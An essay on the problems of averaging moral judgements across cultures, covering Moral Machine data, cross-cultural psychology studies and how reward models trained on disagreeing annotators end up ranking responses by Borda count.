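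How often this happens depends on the ratio between weights. Awad and colleagues found that players from individualistic countries had stronger preferences for saving the greater number and for saving the young than players from collectivistic countries did. They warn that this split may be an important obstacle to a universal machine ethics. The obstacle may be smaller than it looks when number conflicts with age, because both weights are higher in individualistic countries, so their ratio could differ less between the two groups than either weight does.

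### Three trolleys in 42 countries

The website also had a "Classic" mode with three versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment philosophers use to study when it is permissible to kill one person to save several. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people, at least 200 from each country.

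In every version, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, a man can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track leads back towards the five, so diverting the boxcar saves them only because the one person's body stops it. In Footbridge, the man can push a large person off a bridge into the boxcar's path. The death in Switch is a side effect of saving the five, while the death in Footbridge is the means of saving them. Footbridge also requires the man to use force on the victim. Loop does not, but people find it hard to say whether the death is intended or merely foreseen.

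On average across countries, 81 per cent endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge. Endorsement followed this order in all 42 countries. An earlier project covering 19 countries had found two exceptions to the order of Switch and Loop, but these involved few respondents and differences small enough to be chance.

An average preserves any order that every country shares. If support for Switch exceeds support for Loop in each country, it also does in the mean, however the researchers weight the countries. So the pooled judgement that sacrifice is more acceptable in Switch than in Footbridge represents every country in the study.

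The levels, however, varied substantially between countries. As in the cancer survey, the mean can be far from each group's own figure and hide majorities that disagree. The average for Footbridge is so close to half that national majorities almost certainly differ. The average for Switch is 81 per cent, so countries could vary much more before any majority changed sides. Among countries with large samples, the gap between Switch and Loop was similar, but the gap between Loop and Footbridge varied.

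Willingness to sacrifice one person also does not divide neatly between East and West. Americans were among the most willing Westerners, and Chinese and Japanese respondents were among the least willing in Asia, so earlier studies that compared only these countries probably exaggerated the difference between the regions.

A better predictor was relational mobility, which measures how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Across the 23 countries with data, its correlation with support for sacrifice was 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge, and the association held after the researchers controlled for individualism, wealth and religiosity. They explain it by proposing that people distrust someone who endorses such a sacrifice, and that losing friends matters more where new ones are hard to find. This is still a conjecture, because experiments have shown the distrust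 only in Western societies and the correlation comes mostly from a few Asian countries. If it is right, countries may differ partly in what people are willing to say rather than in what they think, although the researchers suggest that social pressure could also change what people think.

### What the average effect measures

An AMCE combines the direction of people's preferences with their intensity, so it can point the opposite way from the majority. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that people are often mistaken when they read a positive AMCE as a sign that most respondents prefer the attribute. The paper studies surveys about election candidates, but the Moral Machine uses the same measure.

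This could happen in a simplified Moral Machine with only two factors, age and crossing legally. Each dilemma sets a young group against an old one, and each group is equally likely to cross legally or illegally. Two in five players always spare the young. The other three spare the group that crossed legally, or the old if both groups crossed legally or both crossed illegally. Both groups have the same legal status in half of the dilemmas, and only the young cross legally in a quarter. These three players therefore spare the young in 25 per cent of dilemmas and the old in 75 per cent, an effect of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. The average effect across all five players is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.1, which favours the young even though three in five players would spare the old when all else is equal.

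A good defence of the measure is that real choices almost always involve several factors at once, and a slight preference that never decides anything should not count as much as one that people act on. Most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate between two otherwise identical ones, but knowing this would not help a campaign. In simple designs, the AMCE works like the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the number of pairwise contests it wins against other options, summed over all voters. This is a reasonable way to pool preferences, provided nobody reports the result as what most people want.

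A large enough average effect also shows which way most players leaned. No player's own effect can exceed 1, so if each player contributed about equally to the data and at least half had an effect of zero or below, the average could not exceed 0.5. The 0.58 for humans over pets therefore means that, under the same assumption, most players leaned towards humans. The 0.49 for the young is slightly too low to guarantee a majority. But most players could have leaned the other way only if nearly half always spared the young and the rest were almost indifferent, which is hard to believe. For weak effects, such as the one for pedestrians, the majority could easily lean the opposite way from the average.

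The political scientists Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley showed that marginal means, which record how often people choose options with a given attribute, are better than effects for comparing subgroups. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment on AI regulation with 14,239 respondents, follows their advice and relies mainly on marginal means. The choice matters little for a factor with only two values, like age in the Moral Machine, where an effect of 0.49 and a survival rate of 74.5 per cent give the same information.

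### Who played and what they could answer

The Moral Machine spread online, and its users were not a representative sample. Awad and colleagues concede that policymakers should not treat the data as definitive evidence of what societies prefer. Among roughly 20,000 users of the Classic mode who answered a survey, 75 per cent were men, 75 per cent were under 32 and 73 per cent had a college education. Young, educated internet users in different countries may be more alike than the general populations of those countries, in which case the studies understate cultural differences and overstate what is universal. However, users' answers correlate with independent measures of their countries' cultures and institutions, so they are not just random noise.

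The global figures also weight each country by its number of players, and the countries in the cluster analysis had from 101 to 448,125 respondents each. Weighting every country equally could change the averages on factors where the clusters differ.

A more basic objection is that the Moral Machine made people choose whom to kill and didn't let them choose to treat everyone alike. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put such questions to 2,352 Americans and Britons. When they had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent would save women. When other participants could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9 per cent did. About 80 per cent chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. Bigman and Gray add that if the website had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias,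 but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object to the wording. In the first two options, the car would "kill" someone, while the third referred only to treating lives equally. That description also fits a car that kills children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this and run a second study, in which the third option was to decide who lives and who dies without considering personal features. On half the questions, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points. Support was still 92.6 per cent for gender and 84.7 per cent for status, but a slim majority now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

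The reply also draws on unpublished data from the website. After their 13 dilemmas, 585,531 users set a slider for each factor, with the middle position meaning equal treatment. The middle was the most common position for gender, fitness, pedestrians and inaction, where the original effects were weak, but not for humans over pets, more lives, the young or the law-abiding. Only social status showed a clear gap between the dilemmas, where people had favoured high-status characters, and the slider, where they chose equality. The sliders started at an estimate based on each user's earlier choices, which may have anchored the answers, though the pattern was the same among users who had moved the relevant slider.

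The exchange does not settle whether a car should consider age, since most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted the car to ignore it and most slider users did not. In 2017 Germany's ethics commission on automated driving prohibited distinctions by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues do not think governments must follow public opinion on this, but they predict a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children.

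Evidence from both sides suggests that people would accept equal treatment regardless of gender and status, at least among Americans, Britons and Moral Machine players. The cultural clusters also differ on these two factors. Some of the apparent conflict between cultures may therefore arise because the question didn't offer equal treatment as an answer, though they could agree on it.

### Averaging the weights

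*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), by Noothigattu and colleagues, proposed a way for a self-driving car to use people's moral preferences. It used 18.25 million comparisons by 1.3 million Moral Machine users. The method estimates a list of weights for each person, one weight per feature of an outcome, and averages the lists. In a dilemma, the car would score both outcomes with the average weights and choose the one with the higher score.

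Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how this affects a minority. They assume two groups, each with identical members, and cases that vary evenly in every direction. A minority of 30 per cent always wins fewer than 30 per cent of the disputed cases, because opposing weights partly cancel and what remains mostly favours the majority. Their formulas give the following results when everyone answers honestly.

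| Share of all cases on which the groups disagree | Share of disputed cases that a 30 per cent minority wins |
|---|---|
| One sixth | 29.6% |
| One half | 25.8% |
| Five sixths | 12.5% |
| All | 0% |

Dishonest answers make the problem worse because, whatever weights the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate its own so that the average equals what it really wants. Any stable outcome, in which neither group gains by changing its answers, therefore gives the majority every disputed case. With a 30 per cent minority, a stable outcome exists unless the groups disagree on more than about 86 per cent of cases.

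The cultures in the Moral Machine are near the benign end of the table. Under these assumptions, two groups that agree about the direction of every factor can disagree on at most half of all cases, so an honest 30 per cent minority would win at least a quarter of its disputes. Players also had little reason to exaggerate, because their answers would not control real cars. A public vote on the weights in real cars would give people a reason to exaggerate.

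### The data as a standard for AI models

Researchers have begun to score AI models by how closely their choices match those of Moral Machine players. Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, used the Moral Machine website's code to generate 6,500 dilemmas and put them to language models in ten languages. They calculated each model's nine AMCEs and measured how far these were from those of human players. All the models they could evaluate differed from people, and Meta's Llama 3 tended to choose saving fewer lives over saving more.

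That reversal is informative, because hardly any human population shares it. The distance score is harder to justify. A model that always saved humans before pets would have an effect of 1, which is 0.42 away from the human 0.58. A model that barely distinguished them, with an effect of 0.2, would be only 0.38 away and so would score better. The human figure is below 1 partly because people disagree and make mistakes, and a good decision-maker has no reason to imitate the effects of either. The study also had to exclude Llama 2, which refused to choose who should die. Given Bigman and Gray's findings, refusing to rank people may be closer to many people's considered view than any permitted answer.

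Matching languages to cultures adds another error. Vida and colleagues assigned each language to the cluster containing most of the countries where it is official, so French counts as Western even though France belongs to the Southern cluster.

Ng and Kasneci avoid some of these problems by comparing only rankings of countries. Instead of asking whom to spare, they asked whom a robot should help first, such as three wheelchair users or one in a hotel evacuation. They collected 57,600 decisions from four models in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, and tested whether the models favoured the larger group more often for countries whose players cared more about numbers. The overall agreement was close to zero (0.086 on a scale from −1 to 1), though one model, Mistral Large, reached 0.315. Prompts that described each country's tendencies helped most consistently, which is unsurprising because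 they gave the model part of the answer. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

The result is convincing evidence that these models did not reproduce the national differences in the data. It is less clear whether they should have. Ng and Kasneci say that the data describe tendencies, not how anyone should act, and they acknowledge that applying a benchmark about fatal crashes to everyday help is risky. A preference about who should die in a crash may not apply to a queue for a welfare appointment.

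*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects more broadly to what it calls the tyranny of the mean. An average of moral judgements tends to reflect the majority or the status quo, which does not make it right. Majorities in parts of Europe are prejudiced against Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could learn the same prejudice. The preference for high-status characters in the Moral Machine's own data is a milder case. An audit that rewarded a model for reproducing it would reward a preference that the players themselves rejected on the sliders.

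The data can therefore show that a model departs from almost everyone, or that it treats all countries alike where their players differed, but they cannot be used to set a target rate for each country. Japan had the weakest preference of all 117 countries for saving the greater number, but its players still favoured doing so. If a robot always helped three people before one, in Tokyo and everywhere else, the audit would count it as insensitive to culture. But the Japanese answers don't imply that the robot in Tokyo should sometimes help the one person first.

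## Cases that cultures understand differently

Players of the Moral Machine all saw a car with failed brakes, and presumably few doubted what was happening. Cultures can understand other cases differently. *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) discusses a custom in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar that forbids widows to eat fish. Americans see the rule as an arbitrary convention. People in Bhubaneswar believe that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, and that a widow who eats it will act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. An American who calls the meal harmless and an Indian who calls it wrong disagree about what the widow is doing, so their verdicts are poor evidence that they have different values.

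This is a difference of understanding. A rough way to tell it from a difference of weight is to ask whether the groups would still disagree if they described the case in the same words. They might not disagree about the fish, since people in both places would presumably condemn a widow for knowingly insulting her husband. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and colleagues made this objection to a study that had used such cases as evidence of different moralities. The two imagined cultures that had to choose between one child and three elderly people had a difference of weight, because they described the accident in the same words and still disagreed.

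The shared description has to leave out the verdict, because two groups that agree to call a killing "murder" have already agreed that it was wrong. The test is also harder to apply when people agree on what happened but disagree about whether it is a moral matter, as they do with some offensive acts and some requests for help.

Suppose Americans rate the widow's meal at 0 (neutral) and people in Bhubaneswar rate it at −3 (very wrong). The mean is −1.5. If eating fish has no effect on desire, both groups' values imply a rating near 0, and if it does, they imply a rating near −3. Treating −1.5 as a hedge between the two beliefs gives each an even chance of being true, but those odds come from how many people the researchers recruited in each place, which is not evidence about whether fish affects desire.

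### Accidents

Western law treats deliberate harm as worse than accidental harm, and so do participants in most psychology experiments. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) interviewed 322 people in ten societies to test whether people elsewhere agree. Eight were small-scale societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania and the Himba of Namibia, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine.

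Each person heard four stories, in which a man hit someone, poisoned a well, took another person's bag or ate forbidden food. He acted on purpose in one story and by accident in another. In the other two, his intention was unstated, but he had a reason to do it or a reason not to. Listeners rated how bad the act was, how much the man deserved punishment, and what others would think of him.

An intention or a motive multiplied the odds of a harsher judgement by about five. For example, if half of listeners would call an accident at least "bad" (odds of 1 to 1), 83 per cent would say so of the deliberate act (odds of 5 to 1). The factor was about 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only 1.5 for forbidden food, which could be due to chance.

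Intention had the largest effect in the two Western societies and no significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. Barrett and colleagues' estimate of the spread implies a factor of about 3 for a society one standard deviation below the average and about 8 for a society one standard deviation above it. The pooled factor of 5 therefore has the right direction for most societies but describes those at either end poorly.

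A second set of stories makes it less likely that Yasawans differ only in giving intention little importance. All ten societies, including Yasawa, excused a man who hit an attacker, and one who hit somebody to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Yasawans did not excuse an honest mistake, such as hitting someone wrongly believed to be in a real fight, though people in Los Angeles treated this as a strong excuse.

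Barrett and Saxe (2021) suggest in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* that people may understand such cases differently. Where water is scarce, putting any substance into a shared well may seem so dangerous that having done it by accident is hardly a defence. Listeners there may agree with Californians that reasonable mistakes deserve forgiveness, but not think this mistake was reasonable.

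People may also have different purposes in judging. Some want to decide who is to blame, and others want to repair the damage and restore peace. American law separates these purposes by awarding compensatory damages for the victim's loss and punitive damages for outrageous conduct. Americans without legal training also think accident victims should be compensated whether or not anyone meant harm.

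In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Astuti and Bloch (2015) found that people in Madagascar care both about whether wrongdoers are to blame and about what the wrong will do to society. They believe that incest brings catastrophe even when the couple did not know they were related, and the whole community has to make amends. They understand well that the couple may be blameless, although their response can look like indifference to intention. They are more troubled by what would become of society. For ordinary wrongs, such as breaking a neighbour's bucket, Barrett and Saxe report that Malagasy adults clearly distinguish accidents, which call for an apology and restitution, from deliberate damage, which brings a village assembly and punitive damages.

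Imagine that a man's cooking fire spreads and burns down a neighbour's house. Two groups agree that he must pay for the house and that he is not to blame. A survey asks them only how seriously the village should treat the matter, from 0 to 10. One group thinks about the loss of the house and answers 8, while the other thinks about whether the man is to blame and answers 2. A reader who sees the mean of 5 might conclude that people consider him partly to blame, which nobody does. If the survey had asked about payment and blame separately, the two groups would have given the same answers.

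This explanation is less certain for the 2016 results. The interviewers asked about badness, punishment and reputation, and the three answers were closely correlated, so people were probably not thinking only of compensation. Later work also supports a real difference in Fiji. McNamara and colleagues, whose study Barrett and Saxe describe, found that indigenous Fijians on Yasawa judged accidental harm more harshly than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did. Yasawans also responded more than the others to a prompt to consider a character's thoughts, perhaps because they do not usually do so when judging.

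Barrett and Saxe argue that the role of intention varies mostly between contexts within a society, and much less between societies as wholes. One figure they cite, the large interaction between story and society in the 2016 data, is weak support for this because it reflects differences in how harshly societies judge theft or poisoning, whatever the man intended. The more relevant interaction, among intention, story and society, had a variance of 0.23, about the same as the 0.26 for overall differences between societies in the effect of intention. Both kinds of variation therefore seem to matter.

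### Acts that offend and hurt nobody

Haidt and colleagues wanted cases in which beliefs about harm could not explain the disagreement, so they wrote stories about offensive acts without victims. A woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces. A son breaks a promise to his dying mother that he would visit her grave every week. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. Adults also heard about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it.

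The researchers interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Recife in the poor north-east and Porto Alegre in the richer south. They chose 60 adults and 60 children in each city, half from well-off backgrounds and half from poorer ones. The well-off adults were university students. After each story the interviewer asked whether the act was wrong, whether it hurt anyone, and whether someone should stop or punish the actor. The interviewer also described one country where people often did this and another where they never did, and asked whether both customs were acceptable. People who said one custom was bad were treating their judgement as universal, which many philosophers regard as the defining feature of a moral judgement.

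The table gives the percentage of adults' judgements that were universal in this sense. The last two columns cover only answers from people who had said that the act hurt nobody but would bother them to see.

| City | Poorer adults | Students | Poorer adults, harmless but offensive | Students, harmless but offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife | 70 | 26 | 76 | 33 |
| Porto Alegre | 64 | 29 | 79 | 28 |
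| Philadelphia | 63 | 14 | 60 | 10 |

In the last two columns, the gap between poorer adults and students stays almost the same in Recife (44 points before, 43 after) and Philadelphia (49 and 50), and grows from 35 to 51 in Porto Alegre. It should have shrunk if people disagreed only because some of them saw a victim. The researchers counted spirits, including the dead mother's, as victims, so beliefs like those people in Bhubaneswar hold about widows don't explain the gap well either.

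The anthropologist Richard Shweder proposed that cultures draw on three codes of ethics. In the ethics of autonomy, a person is an individual with preferences, and moral rules protect that person from harm and injustice. In the ethics of community, a person holds a role in a larger group and owes duty, respect and obedience. In the ethics of divinity, a person is a spiritual being who should stay pure, so degrading acts are wrong even if they affect nobody else.

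The reasons people gave fit part of this theory. Philadelphia students appealed to autonomy in 59 per cent of their justifications, compared with 16 per cent for poorer adults in the same city and 15 per cent in Recife. Poorer adults appealed more to community, or simply restated the rule. The evidence for a separate code of divinity is weaker, because no group used it in more than 16 per cent of its justifications, and it was the most common reason only in the chicken case.

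People did not all mean the same thing by "wrong", although by the test of shared description their disagreement looks like a difference of weight, since those who agreed that nobody was hurt still reached different verdicts. Philadelphia students called the acts wrong in 40 per cent of cases, but wanted to stop or punish the actor in only 19 per cent and made a universal judgement in only 14 per cent. For poorer adults in Recife, the figures were 91, 63 and 70 per cent. Many students apparently called an act "wrong" when they found it distasteful but considered it the actor's own business.

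A student might be considering whether the woman may do what she likes with her own flag, while a poorer adult considers whether this is a decent way to treat a flag. Somebody could answer yes to the first question and no to the second without contradiction. If half the respondents say "perfectly OK" and half say "very wrong", the average is "a little wrong". That would mean the woman is only partly entitled to use her own property, if it answers the student's question, or that she was only slightly disrespectful, if it answers the other. Neither group believes either claim.

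### Helping family, friends and strangers

People can also agree that help would be good but disagree about whether it is a duty. In *Perceptions of social responsibilities in India and in the United States*, Miller, Bersoff and Harwood (1990) gave 400 Indian and American adults and children stories about someone who failed to help a person in need. The need was life-threatening, moderately serious or minor, and the person who failed to help was a parent, a best friend or a stranger.

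Indians tended to see all nine combinations as moral matters. Americans tended to see only four that way: the three in which a life was at stake and the one in which a parent ignored a child's moderately serious need. The two groups therefore agreed that leaving a stranger to die was a moral matter, but disagreed about whether refusing a friend a small favour was one.

Even when a life is at stake, whether cultures agree depends on what the helper has to do. LibreTexts' *Cultural Issues In Helping* describes a later study in which Indian students were more likely than American students to think that donating bone marrow to save a life was morally required. The Americans were more likely to say it was up to the donor.

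Americans who call help a personal choice may still value it highly, and the United States has ranked near the top of the Charities Aid Foundation's World Giving Index for helping strangers. Americans and Indians may judge help differently partly because they see duty differently. *A Cultural Psychology of Agency*, an overview of a long research programme, reports that Americans associate more satisfaction with acting autonomously than with meeting social expectations, while Indians associate high satisfaction with both. An American may therefore feel that calling a favour a duty makes it less generous, while an Indian may see no conflict between duty and generosity.

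Suppose a woman refuses to help a friend move house, and a survey asks how wrong this was. An Indian respondent may consider whether she did what a friend owes, and an American whether anyone else has a right to complain. Averaging "duty" and "choice" gives a partial duty, which doesn't settle whether she did what friends owe each other or whether her friend may complain.

Some disagreements about helping are about how much weight to give each obligation. Miller and Bersoff later made people choose between an obligation of justice and an obligation to another person. Most Indians gave priority to the person and most Americans to justice. Averaging their answers makes more sense in this case, since both groups are at least weighing the same two obligations.

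### Insults and retaliation

The psychologists Angela Leung and Dov Cohen distinguish cultures of dignity, honour and face. In a dignity culture, people have a worth that others cannot take away, so an insult is unpleasant but changes little. In an honour culture, a person's worth depends partly on reputation, and a man may lose that worth if he lets an insult pass. In a face culture, a person's worth depends on what others grant them within a hierarchy, so someone may lose more standing by hitting back than by leaving the matter to superiors.

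In experiments published in 1996, Cohen, Richard Nisbett and colleagues had an accomplice bump into male students at the University of Michigan and insult them. The insult had relatively little effect on students from the North. Students from the South, which the researchers consider an honour culture, were more likely to think that it had damaged their reputation for manliness. Their levels of testosterone and the stress hormone cortisol also rose more, and they behaved more aggressively afterwards.

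The experiments recorded reactions, and a man can be furious about an insult while believing it would be wrong to hit back. Ethnographic reports of blood revenge are closer to moral judgements. Barrett and Saxe note that in many societies with this custom, a dead man's family may take revenge even if the killer acted by accident or in self-defence. The family's right does not depend on whether the killer deserves to die.

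If a man hits someone who insulted him in public, people from a dignity culture may see an assault provoked by mere words, while people from an honour culture may see a defence against an attack that had already begun. If the two groups rated the act −3 and +2, the average would be −0.5, or slightly wrong. Neither group believes this, since the first thinks the act was seriously wrong and the second thinks it was not wrong at all. The test of shared description helps only moderately here, because "attack" and "defence" already contain much of the verdict. The groups could still agree in neutral words that the man will lose friends and business if he does nothing. If agreeing on this ended their dispute, they had disagreed about the social consequences of an insult, and if it did not, they disagree about how far protecting a reputation justifies violence.

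### When the numbers mean different things

Pooling can go wrong even when everyone understands a case the same way, because people use rating scales differently. Haidt and colleagues offered the answers "perfectly OK", "a little wrong" and "very wrong", but did not average them, because people might not see the middle answer as halfway between the other two. They compared only how often people saw anything wrong.

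People often rate themselves against others in their own society, which Steven Heine and colleagues named the reference-group effect in 2002. Suppose members of culture A spend an average of ten hours a week helping relatives and members of culture B spend four. They rate their own helpfulness from 1 to 7, choosing 4 if they do what people around them expect and moving one point for every two hours above or below that. If people in each culture expect what their average member does, both cultures average 4, and the six-hour difference doesn't show up in the ratings. If people in A expect twelve hours of one another and people in B expect four, A averages 3 and B averages 4, so A appears less helpful even though its members help more than twice as much.

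The effect mainly concerns how people describe themselves, but judgements of other people's conduct can have a similar problem. An annotator who rates how rude a chatbot's reply is is likely to judge it by local manners, and the rating does not record what those manners are.

People also differ in how readily they choose the ends of a scale. Suppose culture A mildly disapproves of a practice and culture B clearly approves of it. If both used a scale from −3 to +3 in the same way, A would answer −1 and B would answer +2, giving the correct mean of +0.5. But if people in A prefer emphatic answers and record −3, while people in B are cautious and record +1, the mean is −1, so the pooled result is disapproval when it should be approval.

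Researchers can try to correct for such habits by rescaling each culture's answers to the same average and spread, but this also removes real differences. If A condemns more practices than B, its average should be lower, and rescaling makes the two averages equal. Researchers can't tell from the ratings alone whether a low average comes from strict morals or from a habit of giving low numbers. They can also have everyone rate a few fixed stories first and use those answers to calibrate the rest. This works only if all the cultures understand the fixed stories in the same way, so the widow's fish would be a bad choice.

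Preference comparisons solve part of the problem. An annotator who would rate two responses at −3 and −2 and another who would rate them at 0 and +1 both prefer the second response. Annotators who tend to give harsh, mild or extreme numbers can still rank the responses in the same order. However, the comparison doesn't show that the first annotator found both responses bad. Local standards can also still affect the result if annotators are asked to choose the "more respectful" response, since they may disagree about which one that is.

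Comparisons between responses do not show whether annotators understand a case differently. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to help a friend move house, and annotators choose between a response that recommends helping and one that recommends staying at home. An Indian annotator may choose helping because friends owe each other help, and an American because helping would be generous. The dataset records the same choice for both. But if another user asks whether to reproach a friend who refused to help, the Indian annotator may say yes and the American no. As in Mongin's bridge example, agreement on one case does not reliably predict agreement on the next.

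Asking annotators for their reasons recovers some of the information missing from their choices alone. In *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, Kumar and Jurgens (2025) asked speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish to choose between two actions in moral dilemmas. For some of the dilemmas, annotators also rated from 1 to 5 how well each of four ethical principles described their choice. All the groups rated good character highly. Arabic and Hindi speakers also gave high ratings to people's rights, Spanish speakers to the good of the majority, and Russian speakers to following rules.

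In every language, people chose the first and second actions about equally often overall. This is little evidence of agreement, because two groups could each split evenly while making opposite choices on every dilemma. Speakers of one language may also give higher ratings in general, so it is safer to compare how each group ranks the four principles than to compare the ratings themselves. Only three people in each language judged each dilemma, so the data are better suited to describing broad tendencies than to finding a culture's answer to any one case.

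### How much is shared

These studies also found a good deal of agreement. Every society in the 2016 study accepted self-defence as an excuse for hitting someone. In the Brazilian and American interviews, at least 77 per cent of every adult group wanted to stop or punish a girl who hurt a boy by pushing him off a swing. Indians and Americans both considered it a moral failing to ignore a person whose life was in danger.

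A broader case for universal morals comes from the theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting prior possession. Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgements of these behaviours. Of the 962 they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired open theft as a sign of courage.

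This is strong evidence that no society regards helping relatives or being brave as bad in general. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because an ethnographer who writes that a people values bravery has summarised many opinions as one. As in the accident dilemmas, societies that agree on each principle may still disagree about what to do when principles conflict. Two societies may approve of both family loyalty and fairness, yet disagree about whether a judge should be lenient with a cousin.

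Shared principles can also produce different verdicts. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports evidence that people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tend to condemn wrongdoing less when it happened long ago or far away, or when local authorities consider it acceptable. If authorities in two places disagree about an act, people there who share this tendency will disagree about it too.

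A universalist can therefore hope that much disagreement will disappear once people agree on the facts. This is plausible for the widow's fish. The flag and dog cases are evidence that it won't happen in general, because students and poorer adults still judged the acts differently when they agreed that nobody was hurt. A universalist can still maintain that one side is mistaken about whether disrespect is wrong in itself, but that dispute is not about who was hurt.

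Cultural differences in understanding can also be very small. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked readers in 14 language-and-country groups to read plot summaries of 14 novels and write down the moral of each. Readers can draw different morals from the same story. One reader of *The Ant and the Grasshopper* may conclude that hard work pays, and another that people with plenty should share. Wu and Piper measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. Answers from readers with different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. The average for readers with the same language was only 0.011 higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

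So readers disagreed about the stories, but hardly along cultural lines. However, the measure is crude and may miss distinctions like the one between a duty and a kindness. The study also used one novel per country and recruited its readers online. Two large AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, also wrote morals for the stories. These were closer to a typical reader's moral than another reader's was. Wu and Piper suggest that the models approximate the centre of many human interpretations. The models' answers also varied less between languages than people's did, so a moral that readers like can still leave out much of what readers see in a story.

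### Cultures are not single minds

The finding about Yasawa easily becomes a stereotype. *Moral intuitions are surprisingly variable*, an online essay, uses the 2016 study to argue that one culture in Fiji judged "exclusively based on consequences". Yet the people of Yasawa excused self-defence and necessity, even though the victim was hit just as hard. *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, a reply to the study, makes the more modest point that people everywhere may take intentions into account, but in different ways.

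Some psychologists earlier made the mistake of ranking cultures. Lawrence Kohlberg described moral development as a series of stages, with abstract principles above convention. Because people in collectivist societies appealed to convention more often, some psychologists concluded that their way of life held back their moral development. The review *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* presents the alternative view that Kohlberg's supposedly universal standard was typically Western, and that other moralities can be equally sophisticated. Pooling judgements does not remove this kind of bias if the people who write the questions treat only harm and rights as moral matters.

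Grouping answers by country can also hide the largest division in the data. Haidt later wrote that judgements had varied much more by social class within countries than between Brazil and the United States. The adults' answers support this. Averaged across the groups in the table, 47 per cent of the Brazilian adults' answers and 39 per cent of the American adults' answers were universal judgements, a gap of about 9 points before rounding. The gap between poorer adults and students was 43 points. Among the children, however, both gaps were about 30 points, so country mattered as much as class.

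The samples were also small, with 30 people in each of Haidt's groups and about 32 per society in the intention study. With 30 people, a figure of 50 per cent for a single story could easily be 18 points too high or too low. The class difference is more secure because it appeared across several stories, in all three cities, and among both adults and children. It could still reflect more than income, since in Philadelphia all the students were white and all the poorer adults were black. In Porto Alegre, however, everyone was white and the class difference remained.

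An international sample of annotators can therefore be less varied than a local one. Adding an equal number of Recife students to a group of Philadelphia students would raise the share of universal judgements from 14 to 20 per cent, while adding the same number of poorer Philadelphia adults instead would raise it to about 39 per cent.

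## What a reward model learns from annotators who disagree

When annotators disagree, a reward model trained in the standard way scores a response by how often it wins comparisons. This score differs from the average of the annotators' values because it reflects the strength of their preferences only indirectly, if at all.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that, with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a response to a randomly chosen rival. Hidden context is anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's culture or how they interpret the instructions.

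The proof is short, especially in the version that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Raising a response's score raises the predicted chance that it beats each rival. If the model predicts too few wins for response a overall, a higher score would fit the data better, and if it predicts too many, a lower score would. At the best fit, predicted and actual wins must therefore be equal for every response:

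Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(c)))) = Σ p(a, c).

Both sums run over all responses c, and p(a, c) is the share of annotators who prefer a to c, or one half when c = a. The left side depends on a only through its score r(a), and increases as r(a) increases. So if a has more actual wins than b, a must have the higher score.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score. In practice, a reward model is trained on few comparisons per prompt and has to generalize from similar text, so its ranking only approximates Borda count.

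### The majority's favourite can lose

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the consequences with five people and three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. The table shows how many of the five prefer each colour to each of the others.

| | Over red | Over blue | Over green | Total |
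|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Blue is the first choice of a majority, but red has the highest Borda count. With green's score set to 0, the best-fitting scores are 1.55 for red and 1.24 for blue. These imply that 58 per cent of people prefer red to blue, when only 40 per cent do. No set of scores can match all three comparisons, so training matches each colour's Borda count instead.

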